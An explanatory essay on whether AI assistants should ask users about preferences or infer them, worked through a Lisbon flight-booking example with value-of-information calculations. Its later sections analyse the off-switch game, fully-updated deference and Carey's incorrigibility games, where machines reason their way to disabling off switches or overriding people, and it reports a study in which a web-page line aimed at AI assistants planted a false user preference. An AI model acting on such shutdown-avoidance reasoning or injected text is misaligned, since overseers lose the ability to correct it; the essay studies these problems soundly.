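# When an AI system should ask people about their preferences rather than infer them in advance

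## The choice between asking, inferring and acting

People who give an AI assistant a job rarely specify everything they want from the result. The assistant can ask about a missing preference, infer a likely answer from what it already knows about the person, or act without knowing and leave the person to object. Statisticians, interface researchers and AI developers have each approached this choice from the perspective of their own field.

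Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday. Two tickets fit the request, one for $140 with a four-hour wait in Madrid and a direct one for $260. The traveller wants either the cheapest fare or a direct flight but has not said which, so the assistant could book the wrong one.

A request is underspecified when it fits several intentions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, start from almost the same case, a request to book a flight to London that omits budget, departure times and tolerance for layovers. They argue that no model, however capable, can resolve the ambiguity without outside input. That seems right, because even a very capable model needs some information about this particular traveller. But outside input can also be a record, so their further conclusion that the agent must ask is too hasty. In their own illustration, the agent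 infers likely preferences from the user's flight history.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude uses a language model to hold a conversation. An agent is an assistant that can also use tools to search a timetable, fill in a form, pay and send an email, and it can take many such steps without a person directing each one. An assistant that only talks can list both Lisbon tickets, so it matters little that it doesn't know which the traveller prefers, but an agent buying the ticket has to choose one. OpenAI (2025) told its models, in its published rules for their behaviour, to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when asking is appropriate.

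### How an assistant learns a preference, and when

An assistant can learn a preference by asking or by inferring, and it can do either before a decision comes up or when the decision has to be made. Discussions of this subject often conflate how the assistant learns a preference with when it does so. Framing the choice as "ask or remember" assumes that the assistant asks only at the last moment and that everything in its memory was inferred.

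| | In advance | At the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A form asks the new user about flights, and the traveller ticks "direct". | With both tickets in view, the assistant asks: cheapest or direct? |
| Inferring | After a year of direct bookings, the assistant saves a note that the traveller prefers direct flights. | The assistant has no such note, but it sees a Friday meeting in the calendar that only the direct flight would reach in time. |

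Current products and experiments cover all four. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions, which let a user write down in advance what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. This is advance elicitation, which means asking about preferences before the decisions they affect come up. Inference in advance doesn't require the user to state preferences in this way. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information in their past chats. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when the user asks what to have for lunch, even if the user had never mentioned lunch before.

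*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) is a clear example of inferring a preference at the time of the decision, using evidence from earlier conversations. The prompt contains the user's earlier dialogues, the current request and an instruction to fill in what the request omits. If the user has often chosen a particular value, the model should assume they prefer it. If there is no direct precedent, the model should carry over a pattern from other domains, so a traveller who always takes the cheapest hotel would presumably get the cheapest flight.

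An assistant can also wait to ask about a preference until a particular decision depends on it. *PrefDisco* (2025) tests how models use these just-in-time questions. It treats preferences as depending on both the person and the problem. At each turn, the model either asks about one attribute of the answer, such as how much jargon to use, or gives its answer.

Just-in-time questions overlap with clarifying questions, which an assistant asks when a request leaves open something that affects the result. Asking a traveller whether they want the cheapest flight or a direct one is an example of both. Asking whether they mean London in England or London in Ontario clarifies the request but isn't really about a preference. And if the direct flight sells out halfway through the booking, the assistant may need to ask about preferences even though the original request was complete. A request for permission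 is different. Anthropic says in its developer documentation that Claude pauses a task either because it needs approval to use a tool or because it has a clarifying question. "May I buy this ticket?" seeks approval for a choice the assistant has already made, so the traveller can say yes without learning that there was a direct flight.

Preference elicitation is the broadest term for finding out what a person wants, whether by asking, by offering choices or by having them react to examples. An assistant has to keep what it learns early as a stored preference, which is a record of what the person said they wanted or what the model inferred. The record can be wrong from the start. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, varying only what the assistant remembered about the user. In some cases the user had stated the preference, and in others the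 model had inferred it from a remark. In a third set, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, saved a preference for very short answers without warnings every time, although it came from the page and not the user. Afterwards, 93% and 84% of their answers, respectively, missed a critical item.

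### Acting and accepting correction

The assistant can also buy the $140 ticket, tell the traveller, and wait. This requires only a default, not an opinion about the traveller. The traveller's reaction then provides the information that a question would have. Unverifiable World's *The Human at the Console*, a chapter of an online book on acting without certainty, describes this as a loop of acting, observing and correcting. It argues for the loop because people can often identify what they want when they see a finished thing, even if they failed to think of it beforehand.

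An assistant booking a trip has to wait for a reply if it asks the traveller a question, but if it acts, its choice stands unless the traveller notices and objects. It could also combine asking and acting, for example by holding a seat without paying and showing it to the traveller for approval.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early Microsoft Research program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened an appointment with its best guess at the details, which the user could edit before saving. If it could not identify the day, it showed the whole week. Horvitz noted that even a wrong guess left the user in roughly the right part of the calendar.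 Users can close an unwanted appointment form in a second, whereas a system that buys an unwanted ticket can cost them its full price.

People also have preferences about being asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these interaction preferences, and they include when an agent should act alone and how it should request missing information. Someone may let an agent handle work tasks freely but want to confirm any message to family, and may become stricter after a message goes out too early. Similarly, the traveller has one preference about fares and another about whether a $120 difference deserves an interruption, and the assistant starts out knowing neither.

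### From information value theory to assistants with memory

The idea of calculating a question's value comes from statistics and decision theory. According to An Unverifiable World, Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 to measure an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty, and Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966 measured information by how much it improves a decision. Dong and colleagues trace the same principle to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961. The two measures can disagree. For example, learning that the traveller likes window seats reduces the assistant's uncertainty without settling which ticket to buy. Later work adopted the vocabulary of these fields. A system's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the things the person might want. The value of information is how much the system can expect the decision to improve if it learns the answer before acting.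 The question cost is the time, effort and interruption the question imposes, measured in the same units. By the 1990s, interface researchers had split between those who wanted software agents to act for people and those who wanted better tools for people to operate directly. Horvitz proposed combining the two, so that either the person or the program could take the initiative. His twelve principles include using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, limiting the harm from wrong guesses, remembering recent interactions and continuing to learn by observation.

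Widely used assistants now both infer preferences and ask about them. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024, which mostly needed an explicit cue from the user. In April 2025 it gained a background process that drew on past conversations without such cues, and in 2026 a more capable version of that process. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code, a programming agent, found that answering Claude's questions in plain text took users too long. The team tried attaching questions to Claude's plans, then a special text format that Claude did not produce reliably, and finally built a tool that displays the questions with several options and stops the agent until the user answers. Assistants with memory still need to ask questions. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and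 ChatGPT plans around a remembered taste for wildlife photography and a need for strong air conditioning. It then asks exactly which dates the user is free and whether the work hotel is fixed.

### Simulated users

Much of the evidence about when assistants should ask comes from experiments with simulated users instead of people. A simulated user is a language model that answers from a hidden set of preferences. Li and colleagues based four of them on characters from the television shows *The Big Bang Theory* and the American *The Office*. They changed the names so that an agent could not recognize the characters and guess their preferences, and blocked any message that stated a preference outright, so the agent had to learn from the characters' reactions. Researchers use simulated users because recruiting people for every test is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat, according to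 *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026). The paper also warns that a simulated user may sound natural while approving broken work.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how far simulated customers differ from people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people take the simulated customer's place in 165 customer-service tasks, including some flight bookings, with the same agent. They scored 31 language models on how closely each resembled the people in behaviour, task outcomes and feedback. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information too early, lacked real uncertainty and tended not to push back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with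 people.

These faults matter for any experiment on asking. If a simulated traveller volunteers "direct, please" in the first message, questions look unnecessary. If it always answers promptly and clearly, they also look like little trouble to answer. The human comparison is limited too, because the participants were acting out customers whose goals came from a task sheet, and conveying an assigned preference is probably easier than working out one's own. Newer models may imitate people better, though Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators.

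### Five views and four questions of fact

There are five views on what the assistant should do about the Lisbon ticket. The decision-theoretic view is that it should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the question. A second view is that it should settle the traveller's preferences in advance and then buy the ticket without asking. A third favours just-in-time questions, which the assistant asks only once there is a real choice between fares. A fourth is that the assistant should act first and let the traveller correct it. The fifth is that some decisions belong to the person, and the assistant should ask about those even when it could predict the answer.

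They differ on four questions of fact. The first is how much preferences change between the time an assistant learns them and the time it uses them, and whether systems detect the change. Evidence on this has to separate preference drift, a real change over time in what a person wants, from response instability, in which a person answers the same question differently whether or not the preference has changed. The second is how much of a burden questions are to the people who have to answer them. The third is whether language models can identify when a question is worth asking. The fourth is how the value of a question changes during a task, between the traveller's first message and the moment the assistant pays.

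## Asking when the expected gain exceeds the cost

An assistant has to quantify the benefit of an answer to weigh it against the burden of the question. In 1966, Ronald Howard illustrated how to calculate the value of information with a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. He calculated the profit the company could expect without knowing its rivals' bids, and the profit it could expect if a clairvoyant revealed the lowest one beforehand. The difference is the most the company should pay for the information. The information is worth nothing if the company would make the same bid whatever the clairvoyant said.

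### The calculation

The assistant in the flight example initially believes there is a 0.6 probability that the traveller wants the cheapest fare and a 0.4 probability that they want a direct flight. It also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the traveller. Suppose the right ticket is worth 10. The cheap ticket is worth 2 to a traveller who wanted to fly direct, because it means a four-hour stop in Madrid. The direct ticket is worth 4 to a traveller who wanted to save money, who overpays but arrives sooner.

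| Ticket | Traveller wants cheapest (0.6) | Traveller wants direct (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Direct | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |

The last column weights each outcome by its probability. For the cheap ticket, that gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. In general, let b(θ) be the probability the assistant gives to a preference θ, and U(θ, a) the utility of action a to someone with that preference. The expected utility of the action is a sum over all the preferences the assistant considers possible:

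EU(a) = Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

An assistant that acts now should choose the action with the highest expected utility, so the value of acting now, V(b), is the largest of these sums, 6.8.

Now suppose the assistant asks first and the traveller answers truthfully. With probability 0.6 the answer is "cheapest", the assistant buys the cheap ticket, and the result is worth 10. With probability 0.4 the answer is "direct", and the result is again worth 10. The expected value after the answer is 10. For questions with less tidy answers, the assistant has to go through each possible answer y, work out what it would then believe, find the best action under that new belief, and weight the results by the probability p(y) of each answer:

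V(after asking) = Σ p(y) × V(b after y)

The value of information is V(after asking) − V(b), which here is 10 − 6.8 = 3.2. If the question's cost to the traveller is 1 on the same scale, asking has a net gain of 2.2. Dong and colleagues apply this rule to a set of candidate questions. Their agent asks the one with the largest value minus cost, updates its belief, and repeats until no remaining question has a value greater than its cost.

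The more confident the assistant is, the less it gains by asking. If it gives 95% probability to "cheapest", the cheap ticket already has an expected utility of 9.6, so a truthful answer adds only 0.4 and a question that costs 1 isn't worth asking. With these utilities, and p for the probability of "cheapest", a truthful answer adds 8 × (1 − p) as long as the cheap ticket has the higher expected utility, because with probability 1 − p the answer replaces a ticket worth 2 with one worth 10. If a question costs 1, the assistant should stop asking once its confidence reaches 87.5%.

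That threshold depends on the stakes. If the assistant were booking for a party of ten who all want the same thing, every utility would be ten times as large, but the question would still cost 1. At 95% confidence the answer would then be worth 4, so the assistant should ask. A fixed policy such as "ask below 90% confidence" would treat both bookings the same. Because far more was at stake in a medical diagnosis than in a guessing game, Dong and colleagues' agent kept asking during the diagnosis after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

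### When answers are sometimes wrong

Travellers may misread a question, or say "cheapest" out of habit and later regret it. Suppose the answer matches the real preference 85% of the time, and the assistant starts with a 60% belief in "cheapest". It will hear "cheapest" 57% of the time, which raises that belief to about 89%. The other 43% of the time it will hear "direct", which lowers the belief to about 21%. In both cases, the assistant does best to follow the answer. The expected result is 8.98, so the question is worth about 2.2, down from 3.2 when the answer is always accurate.

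If the assistant starts out 95% confident that the traveller wants the cheapest ticket, the same answer is worth nothing, because the assistant would buy the cheap ticket either way. Hearing "direct" lowers its confidence only to 77%, and the cheap ticket remains the better choice until that confidence drops below 57%. So a traveller could say "direct, please" and the assistant, reasoning correctly from its own belief, would still book the flight with the four-hour wait.

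### Why a free answer cannot lower the expected result

If a question costs nothing, asking it can never make the assistant's expected result worse. The usual reference is a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, however, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

The proof works because the assistant can always ignore the answer. With the traveller who answers correctly 85% of the time, an assistant that asks but buys the cheap ticket regardless expects 9.16 after hearing "cheapest" and 3.67 after hearing "direct". Weighted by how often it hears each answer, these average to 6.8, exactly what it expected without asking. They must, because a coherent belief already accounts for every answer the assistant might hear. Ignoring the answer therefore does not change what it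 expects overall, and the assistant departs from this policy only when it expects to do better. After "direct", it switches to the direct ticket and expects 8.74 instead of 3.67. The question's value of 2.2 comes entirely from the 43% of cases in which the answer changes the decision, with a gain of about 5.1 in each.

Good's proof covers answers that may be false, provided the assistant is certain what the traveller said. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends the proof to a decision maker who is unsure what was said, as an assistant might be after half-hearing a reply on a bad line.

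Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as it stands. One condition it needs is that the same actions remain available after the answer. If the cheap fare is certain to sell out while the assistant waits for a reply, asking leaves only the direct ticket. Its expected utility is 6.4, which is 0.4 less than that of buying the cheap fare without asking, even if the question takes no effort to answer.

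Asking must also change nothing except the assistant's belief. A traveller who would have been happy with the cheap flight may enjoy it less after learning from the question that there was a direct one. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises a more worrying version of this problem, in which an AI system has an incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

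Finally, the assistant's belief has to be sound. At a minimum, the assistant must revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that its expected future belief equals its present one, and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Neth argues that real systems will not meet this standard reliably. Exact Bayesian updating can require an impractical amount of computation, and a system that assigns any probability to updating wrongly should sometimes refuse free information. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may also refuse it, because the evidence might be misleading.

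Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, both prompt a language model again to get its probabilities after each imagined answer. Nothing forces the new probabilities to be consistent with the old ones. Suppose a model gives "cheapest" 60% now and would give it 80% after either of two possible answers. The question's calculated value would be 1.6, even though asking it would provide no information because both answers have the same effect.

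Nguyen-Hien and colleagues address a different gap between the theorem and practice, which is that a language model usually generates new candidate actions after each answer instead of choosing from the same list. They prove that this need not matter much if the model proposes several candidates and picks the best. If each candidate has a 70% chance of being close to the best possible action, five independent candidates will all miss only about 0.2% of the time. They also point out that a system whose actions don't depend on its belief gains nothing from any answer.

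### Reducing uncertainty is a different aim

Many systems choose the question expected to reduce their uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, counted in bits. A belief split evenly between two possibilities has an entropy of one bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of zero. A question's information gain is the drop in entropy expected from its answer.

Suppose the assistant can ask the traveller either "cheapest or direct?" or "window or aisle?" It considers window and aisle equally likely, so the seat question has an information gain of one bit. The fare question, at odds of 60 to 40, has a gain of 0.97 bits. An assistant that maximizes information gain will therefore ask about the seat first. But both flights have plenty of both seats, so the answer wouldn't help it choose between them. For this decision, the seat question is worth zero and the fare question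 is worth 3.2.

A question can be informative about the preference at stake and still have no value. When the assistant was 95% confident that the traveller wanted the cheapest ticket, and the traveller answered correctly 85% of the time, the answer would have moved the assistant's belief to 77% or 99%. It would have bought the cheap ticket either way. Uncertainty and the value of an answer also peak at different probabilities. Uncertainty about the fare preference is greatest at 50%, where a truthful answer is worth 3.0. The answer is worth most, about 3.4, when the assistant gives "cheapest" a probability of 57%, because the two tickets then look equally good.

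Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. If the assistant is scored only on the logarithm of the probability it ends up giving to the truth, the value of a question is exactly the expected drop in entropy. That measure suits a scientist who wants to know the answer for its own sake better than it suits an assistant. In the paper's experiments, a version of the assistant that chose questions by information gain asked up to 2.8 times as many questions for answers of about the same quality.

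An assistant using this rule usually looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a traveller wants the direct flight only if there is a meeting that evening and they have to attend in person. The assistant gives each of these a 40% chance, independently, so "direct" has a probability of 16%. A yes to either question raises that to 40%, but the cheap ticket is still the better choice, so neither question is worth anything on its own. If both answers are yes, however, switching to the direct flight gains 8, so the questions together are worth 0.16 × 8 = 1.28. At a cost of 0.3 each, the assistant should ask both, but if it looks only one question ahead, it will never ask the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has this limitation. Looking further ahead is possible in principle, but the number of possible conversations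 to consider grows very quickly.

### The belief may be wrong

The most serious objection is that every number in the calculation comes from the assistant's own belief. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident that the traveller wants the cheapest flight, because the traveller chose it on every trip last year. The traveller paid for those trips, but an employer is paying for this one, and only 60% of travellers in this position want the cheapest fare. The assistant calculates that asking is worth 0.4, which is less than the cost of 1, so it buys the ticket without asking. Asking was actually worth 3.2, so such travellers end up 2.2 worse off on average, and the assistant cannot detect this loss from its own figures.

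An assistant that is completely certain is even worse off. Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1, so every question about the matter has a calculated value of zero, and even an unprompted "direct, please" would not change the assistant's belief. Dong and colleagues found that the probabilities they obtained from two language models matched the models' accuracy reasonably well in an animal-guessing task, but less well in medical diagnosis, where their experiment set higher stakes.

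*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how far a machine's uncertainty can give it a reason to accept human control. In the game, a robot with a plan can carry it out without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know U, the plan's utility to the human. Switching off has a utility of 0.

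Announcing the plan and waiting is a way of asking. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, accordingly has the same form as the value of a question, with π(U) standing for the probability that the human permits a plan of utility U:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the robot's expected payoff if it waits, and the second is its expected payoff from the better of acting at once and switching off. A rational human permits good plans and stops bad ones, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

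Neth illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its utility to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel first, Alice will accept with probability 0.6, and when she does the hotel is worth 30 on average, so proposing it is worth 18. If Rob instead thinks the utility lies between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. The gain from proposing first has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, much as the value of asking about the Lisbon flight shrank from 3.2 to 0.4.

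The robot's incentive also depends on the human choosing well. If people pressed the switch at random, like a bolt of lightning, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the trade-off for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the human's permission responds to the plan's real utility, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting when it is very unsure and the human can tell good plans from bad ones. As σ² shrinks towards zero, the gain disappears but the expected loss from mistaken corrections remains, so a robot that is certain will wait only for a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that,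 when the human first communicates a preference, a machine that is certain will disable the switch if the human's rationality is limited.

Sometimes a system should not give a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But a car with a badly mistaken idea of where to go would reason the same way about an adult passenger.

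Neth shows that in the second hotel case, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's reply doesn't reflect what she wants, whether through mishearing, self-deception or strategy. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which applies to a system that hears the answer and then chooses freely, because a system that defers commits itself to doing what the person says. In the flight example, the 95% confident assistant expects a value of 9.6 for the traveller if it buys the cheap ticket without asking, but only 9.1 if it promises to follow an answer that is right 85% of the time.

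According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues regard a machine's readiness to override people as a feature of the approach, while Carey regards it as a bug. Neth argues that whether it is a flaw depends on the machine's starting belief. Overruling a mistaken instruction looks sensible if that belief is reasonable and alarming if it is strange. The off-switch game appealed to designers because it seemed to spare them from specifying human preferences correctly. If they must specify the machine's starting belief correctly instead, Neth sees no reason to think that is any easier.

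### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. *Problem of Fully-Updated Deference* builds a general argument on this possibility. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

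The argument starts with an AI system that is unsure which of three goals is right and believes that people know. When its programmers try to switch it off, it takes this as evidence that it has been pursuing the wrong goal. Shutting down then looks attractive, since people will go on to pursue the right one. But the system can do better by continuing to run, learning all it can from observing people, and then pursuing the resulting goal more effectively than they could. After that it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

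*Problem of Fully-Updated Deference* considers several repairs. A designer could make the system believe that it cannot learn the goal by watching people. But the system had a reason to defer only because it thought people's behaviour was connected to the right goal, and that connection also lets it learn the goal from their behaviour. Alternatively, people might act in ways that serve all the remaining possible goals reasonably well, which would reveal little about which is right, but a more capable system could probably find an action that serves all of them better. Or the designer could give the system doubts that no observation could resolve. The system would then act on the average of the possible goals, exactly as if it had a single fixed goal.

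Applied to the Lisbon booking, the argument is that questions lose their value as an assistant learns, until it has no reason to ask any. This is not a problem if the assistant has learned the traveller's preferences correctly. Defenders of the uncertainty approach make the same point about powerful systems. They say that if the true goal was among the possibilities a system started with, the system is right about what people want once it has fully updated, and stopping it would only do harm. Having no reason to ask is therefore a problem mainly when the true goal was not among those possibilities.

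An assistant's questions can easily miss what a person cares about. If an assistant represents travellers' preferences entirely in terms of price and stopovers, it won't discover that a traveller mainly wants to sit with a colleague who has already booked. Studying years of fares won't reveal this, and neither will questions about price and stopovers. Astral Codex Ten gives an absurd example, in which an AI system intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The system has a reason to ask people about their preferences, but asking which colour they like doesn't help them.

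### Errors in the model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) turns this worry into a set of small games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. The human's preferences depend on a hidden number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1 in either case. The human knows θ and recommends an action to the machine. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine believes the risky action is worth 54 rather than −50 if θ is 1.

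The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, assigns it correct probabilities, and can even treat the human's recommendation as evidence. But it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, since 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. The recommendation therefore can't change its decision, and the machine has no reason to follow it. When θ is 1 and the sign is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, the human loses 50. This alone lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, for the same reason.

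The off-switch theorem is correct, but it assumes the machine has the right model of what people value, apart from some unknown quantities it can learn. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when some other part of the system has failed. A safeguard is a poor last resort if it works only when the preferences, the starting probabilities and the list of actions are all free of serious errors.

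### Remedies and their limits

Making the assistant less sure of itself can lead it to ask, but only if it has thought of the particular way it might be wrong. Suppose the 95% confident assistant allows one chance in four that last year's trips are a poor guide and the odds are really 60 to 40. Its overall confidence falls to about 86%, which makes the question worth 1.1, just above its cost, so the assistant asks. Carey notes that a system relying on this protection would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which is far too much to compute.

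Designers also can't simply add doubt everywhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between a machine that ignores human instructions and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

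Another approach is to test the model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues propose that the machine follow the human's instructions for a fixed number of steps while checking whether its model would have predicted them. If the predictions are good, the machine begins to act on its own judgment. If not, it defers permanently. Carey describes an error that this test would miss. Suppose the machine represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, so all of the machine's predictions appear correct, but when the trial period ends it performs the bad one every time.

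Designers could also build the machine to shut down when told to, instead of letting it calculate whether to obey. In Carey's games, such a machine is safe even with the sign error, and the expected value rises to 0.9. The protection fails if the machine can avoid situations in which someone could give the command. Carey tried two ways of removing the incentive to avoid them. A large reward for shutting down leads the machine to shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating the machine for whatever it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch has some disadvantage for it, but fails if avoiding the switch brings even a slight benefit. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. Carey considered this feasible but did not build one.

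*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a more recent version of the idea. It proves that no single reward function can meet all of a standard set of requirements for accepting shutdown and correction across environments where the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. It therefore proposes giving the agent several objectives in strict order of priority. The safety objectives rule out certain actions before the agent considers its task, so confidence about the task cannot outweigh them. Someone still has to write those objectives correctly, and an agent that misclassifies its own actions, like the one in Carey's example, could violate them without detecting it.

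The equivalent for the flight-booking assistant would be a fixed rule to ask "cheapest or direct?" before paying, however confident it is. When its 95% confidence is justified, the rule loses 0.6 per booking, because the answer is worth 0.4 and the question costs 1. When the real odds are 60 to 40, the rule gains 2.2. It therefore produces a net gain if the real odds are 60 to 40 in more than about one in five of the bookings where the assistant is 95% confident. The assistant cannot work out that rate from its own confidence, so someone has to measure it by comparing confident predictions with what travellers wanted.

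## Settling preferences in advance

A rule to ask before paying works only if someone is there to answer. Suppose the $140 fare to Lisbon appears at three in the morning, while the traveller is asleep, and will sell out within the hour. An assistant that stops to ask will lose the fare, but one that already knows what the traveller wants can buy the right ticket at once.

People may not want to be interrupted even when they are available to answer. An agent booking a flight may need the traveller's name, date of birth, travel dates and card details, and it could ask before using each one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that such constant requests defeat the purpose of handing the job to an agent.

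Frequent questions may also get poor answers. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant about the weather and must first decide whether the weather app may message their contacts. A person in a hurry says yes just to see the forecast. An answer they gave at a quieter moment, or a prediction from their other privacy choices, might reflect their preferences better than that "yes".

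One answer can also serve many decisions. A traveller who flies twice a month and always wants a direct flight should have to say so only once, and an assistant that can see a year of direct bookings may not need to ask at all. Some people give the same answer to every request of a certain kind. When Wu and colleagues asked participants which personal data an assistant could share, about 85% of them either allowed every entertainment-related request or refused every one. For travel, shopping and finance, between 32% and 44% were this consistent.

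### An interview before the decisions

Someone who tries to write down all their travel preferences will probably leave things out. In generative active task elicitation, or GATE, a language model interviews the person instead. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It is early work, and its main experiments used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

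The researchers gave the model a description of what it had to find out and the conversation so far, and instructed it to write the most informative next question. After the person replied in their own words, the model received the updated conversation and wrote another question, and this continued for five minutes. One version asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoyed and why. Another asked only yes-or-no questions, and a third invented examples for the person to judge. All three relied on the model to judge which question would be informative, without calculating the question's value.

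The transcript then serves as the stored preference. For each later decision, the model receives the whole transcript and one new case, and estimates the probability that the person would say yes. If a traveller had complained in the interview about a night spent in Madrid airport, the model might estimate a 0.9 probability that they would pay $120 more to fly direct, and the assistant could buy the ticket without asking them again.

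Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested GATE with 388 participants in three domains. Some participants spent five minutes using GATE, while others spent the time writing a description of their preferences or, for articles only, rating real news stories. Participants judged whether they wanted to read each of 16 articles, whether it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings looked like a valid email address. The researchers scored the model on the probability it gave to each person's judgments, with extra credit for improving early in the five minutes.

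Open-ended questions worked better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and roughly as well as written descriptions for the moral cases. But many of the differences were no longer statistically significant by the end of the five minutes, so the interviews' main advantage was speed. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing.

The experiment also showed how badly people can describe their preferences before they see the cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Participants who described their reading tastes in writing rated their coverage of the subject 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the articles. Interviews don't remove this problem. Another participant told the interviewer that an address needn't have a full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted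 an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 predicted this correctly, but the newer GPT-4o relied on the earlier answer and got it wrong.

### When an advance question is cheaper

Participants in the GATE experiment knew what kind of decision was coming. A travel assistant that interviews a new user has to guess which decisions will come up, so some of its questions will be about choices the user never faces.

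Let *a* be the cost of asking in advance, *j* the cost of asking at the decision, and *r* the probability that the matter arises at all. An assistant that waits pays *j* only if the matter arises, so its expected cost is *r* × *j*. Provided the assistant remembers the answers, asking in advance is cheaper only when:

a < r × j

Suppose answering "cheapest or direct?" takes a traveller 1 unit of effort in the middle of a booking but only 0.4 on a sign-up form, because they are already thinking about their settings. If there is a 70% chance that they will ever face this choice, waiting to ask takes 0.7 units on average, so asking on the form saves 0.3. Now suppose the form also includes a question about whether they would spend a night in an airport hotel to save money, which takes the same effort to answer but has only a 5% chance of mattering. Waiting to ask would take 0.05 units on average,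 so asking on the form wastes 0.35. Forty questions like that would take the traveller 16 units of effort and save 2 on average.

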